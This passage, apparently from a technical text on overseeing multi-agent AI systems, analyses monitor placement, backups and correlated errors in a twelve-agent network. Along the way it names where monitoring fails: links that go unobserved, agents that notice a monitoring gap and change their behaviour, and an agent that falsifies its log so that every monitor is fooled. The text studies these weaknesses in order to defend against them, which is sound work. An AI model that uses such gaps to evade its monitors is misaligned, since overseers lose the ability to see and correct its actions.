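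### A removal test on the twelve-agent network

In a removal test, the operator takes out a monitor to measure what the system loses. The operator can first calculate the loss of coverage from the map. Monitors at A, H and L observe all twelve agents. Without A's monitor, coverage falls to six agents, because no other monitor observes A to F. A fourth monitor at B adds no coverage while A's monitor is working, so the greedy algorithm would never choose it. But if A's monitor fails, B's still observes A to F, and coverage stays at twelve.

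| Monitor removed | Agents observed with monitors at A, H and L | Agents observed with monitors at A, B, H and L |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 12 | 12 |
| **A** | 6 | 12 |
| **B** | n/a | 12 |
| **H** | 9 | 9 |
| **L** | 11 | 11 |

The backup doesn't cover every link. The four monitors together observe all 15 links, but without A's monitor, the other three observe only 10. For example, no monitor reads the messages between A and C, although both agents still count as observed because each also exchanges messages with B.

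The backup at B cannot replace the monitor at H, which is now the most damaging one to lose. To keep observing all twelve agents after any single monitor fails, the operator needs at least six monitors, two each at A, H and L. This assumes that a monitor can fail while its position remains usable. If A itself crashes or stops sharing its records, both monitors there stop observing at the same time. To protect against losing any one position, the operator needs seven monitors, one each at A, B, H, I, J, K and L. I and J each need a monitor because H is their only neighbour.

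A test on a running copy of the system can reveal problems that the map doesn't show. The operator plants known violations, switches off one monitor, and records how many violations the others catch and how quickly. The operator then deletes that monitor's reports from the normal run's data, as Flack and colleagues did with the macaques' interactions, and compares the two results. If the other monitors catch fewer violations or take longer when the monitor is actually switched off, they may have been overloaded, or the agents may have noticed the gap and changed their behaviour.

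The operator can also test what happens when the monitor is wrong, which switching it off doesn't reveal. To do this, the operator makes the monitor falsely report a harmless hub in the copy as malicious and sees whether anything stops the system from cutting the hub off. BlindGuard made this kind of error in the star network, and a spare monitor would not have prevented it unless the system required both monitors to agree.

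### Why a copy of the same model is a weak backup

A backup is also supposed to catch what the first monitor misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. But two copies of one model tend to find the same cases difficult. Suppose that 8 of the 10 percentage points are violations that every copy misses. The chance that both miss a violation is then:

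s + (m − s)² / (1 − s) = 0.08 + 0.02² / 0.92 ≈ 0.08

Here m is each monitor's miss rate and s is the shared part. The second copy reduces missed violations from 10% to about 8%, and further copies barely reduce them.

| Monitors | Missed out of 1,000 violations |
|---|---|
| **One monitor** | 100 |
| **Two copies that share most errors** | About 80 |
| **Two equally good monitors with independent errors** | 10 |
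| **The first monitor and a weaker one that misses 30%, with independent errors** | 30 |

The weaker monitor is a much better backup than the second copy, although it misses three times as many violations on its own. In practice, different models may also share some errors, for instance from learning on similar data. The operator can measure this by giving both monitors the same planted violations and counting how many both miss.

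Monitors can also share errors because they read the same source. If A falsifies its log, every monitor that relies on that log will be wrong, whatever model it uses. A monitor at B that reads B's own message records has a better chance of noticing the discrepancy.

Shared errors also weaken groups that make decisions together. Liu and colleagues' theorem assumes independent errors in its effective number of opinions. If the errors of every pair of agents have a correlation of 0.2, a standard statistical formula gives n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1)) effective opinions for n agents with equal weight, which is only about 4 for 24 agents. The pricing rule can't fix this because it changes how much attention each agent gets, not the errors they make.

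### What the remedies cost

Backups use computing time even when nothing is wrong, and they need spare capacity for an emergency. Running a backup all the time uses more computing time than starting it after a failure, but it avoids a gap in monitoring while the operator notices the failure and responds. A continuously running backup can also share the load. If a monitor at B takes over the link between A and B, A's monitor receives 50 messages a minute instead of 60 and can keep up.

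**Rotation** gives the central role to different agents in turn. It limits how long one compromised judge can favour or harm the same agents, but it doesn't reduce the average harm. If one of three judges is compromised and they take equal turns, the compromised judge still decides a third of all cases. Rotation does let the operator compare how the three judge similar cases, but this works only if the judges differ, since three copies of one model may make the same mistake. Each handover also takes time and may lose context. Rotating the working role can also worsen results, because less capable agents spend time at the centre. In the colouring task with 16 agents, there were 9.3 conflicts with the strong agents at the hubs and 15.1 with them at the edge, so splitting their time equally would give about 12.2.

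**Separating work from judgement** requires at least one more agent, which needs access to the original evidence because a reviewer that sees only A's summary can't find what A left out. To save money, the operator can let A review everyone else and use a separate reviewer only for A's own work.

The operator should also separate the power to raise an alarm from the power to cut an agent off. A second check before the cutoff prevents some of the damage from false alarms, but an attack can spread during the check. In the star network that Miao and colleagues tested, the attack success rate without a defence was 33% after one round of messages, 45% after two and 50% after three. As a compromise, the operator can hold back the accused agent's messages during the check and release them if the alarm turns out to be false. The second check is even more important when peers report a central agent,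 because a rival may gain from having that agent removed.

Using different models for the monitors means maintaining separate instructions and alarm thresholds for each. It can also increase false alarms. If two monitors each flag 5% of harmless messages and either can raise an alarm, together they flag nearly 10% when their errors are independent, but only 6% when both flag the same 4%. Requiring both to agree would cut false alarms to 0.25% in the independent case, but if each independently missed 10% of violations, 19% would get through. A sensible rule lets either monitor hold back a message but requires both to agree before the system cuts off a hub.

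An operator who can afford only one more monitor in the twelve-agent network could put it at B, using a different and perhaps cheaper model. It would back up A's monitor if that one broke down, handle some of its traffic, and catch some of the violations it misses. The next monitor should go to H, because a failure there would still leave three agents unobserved.
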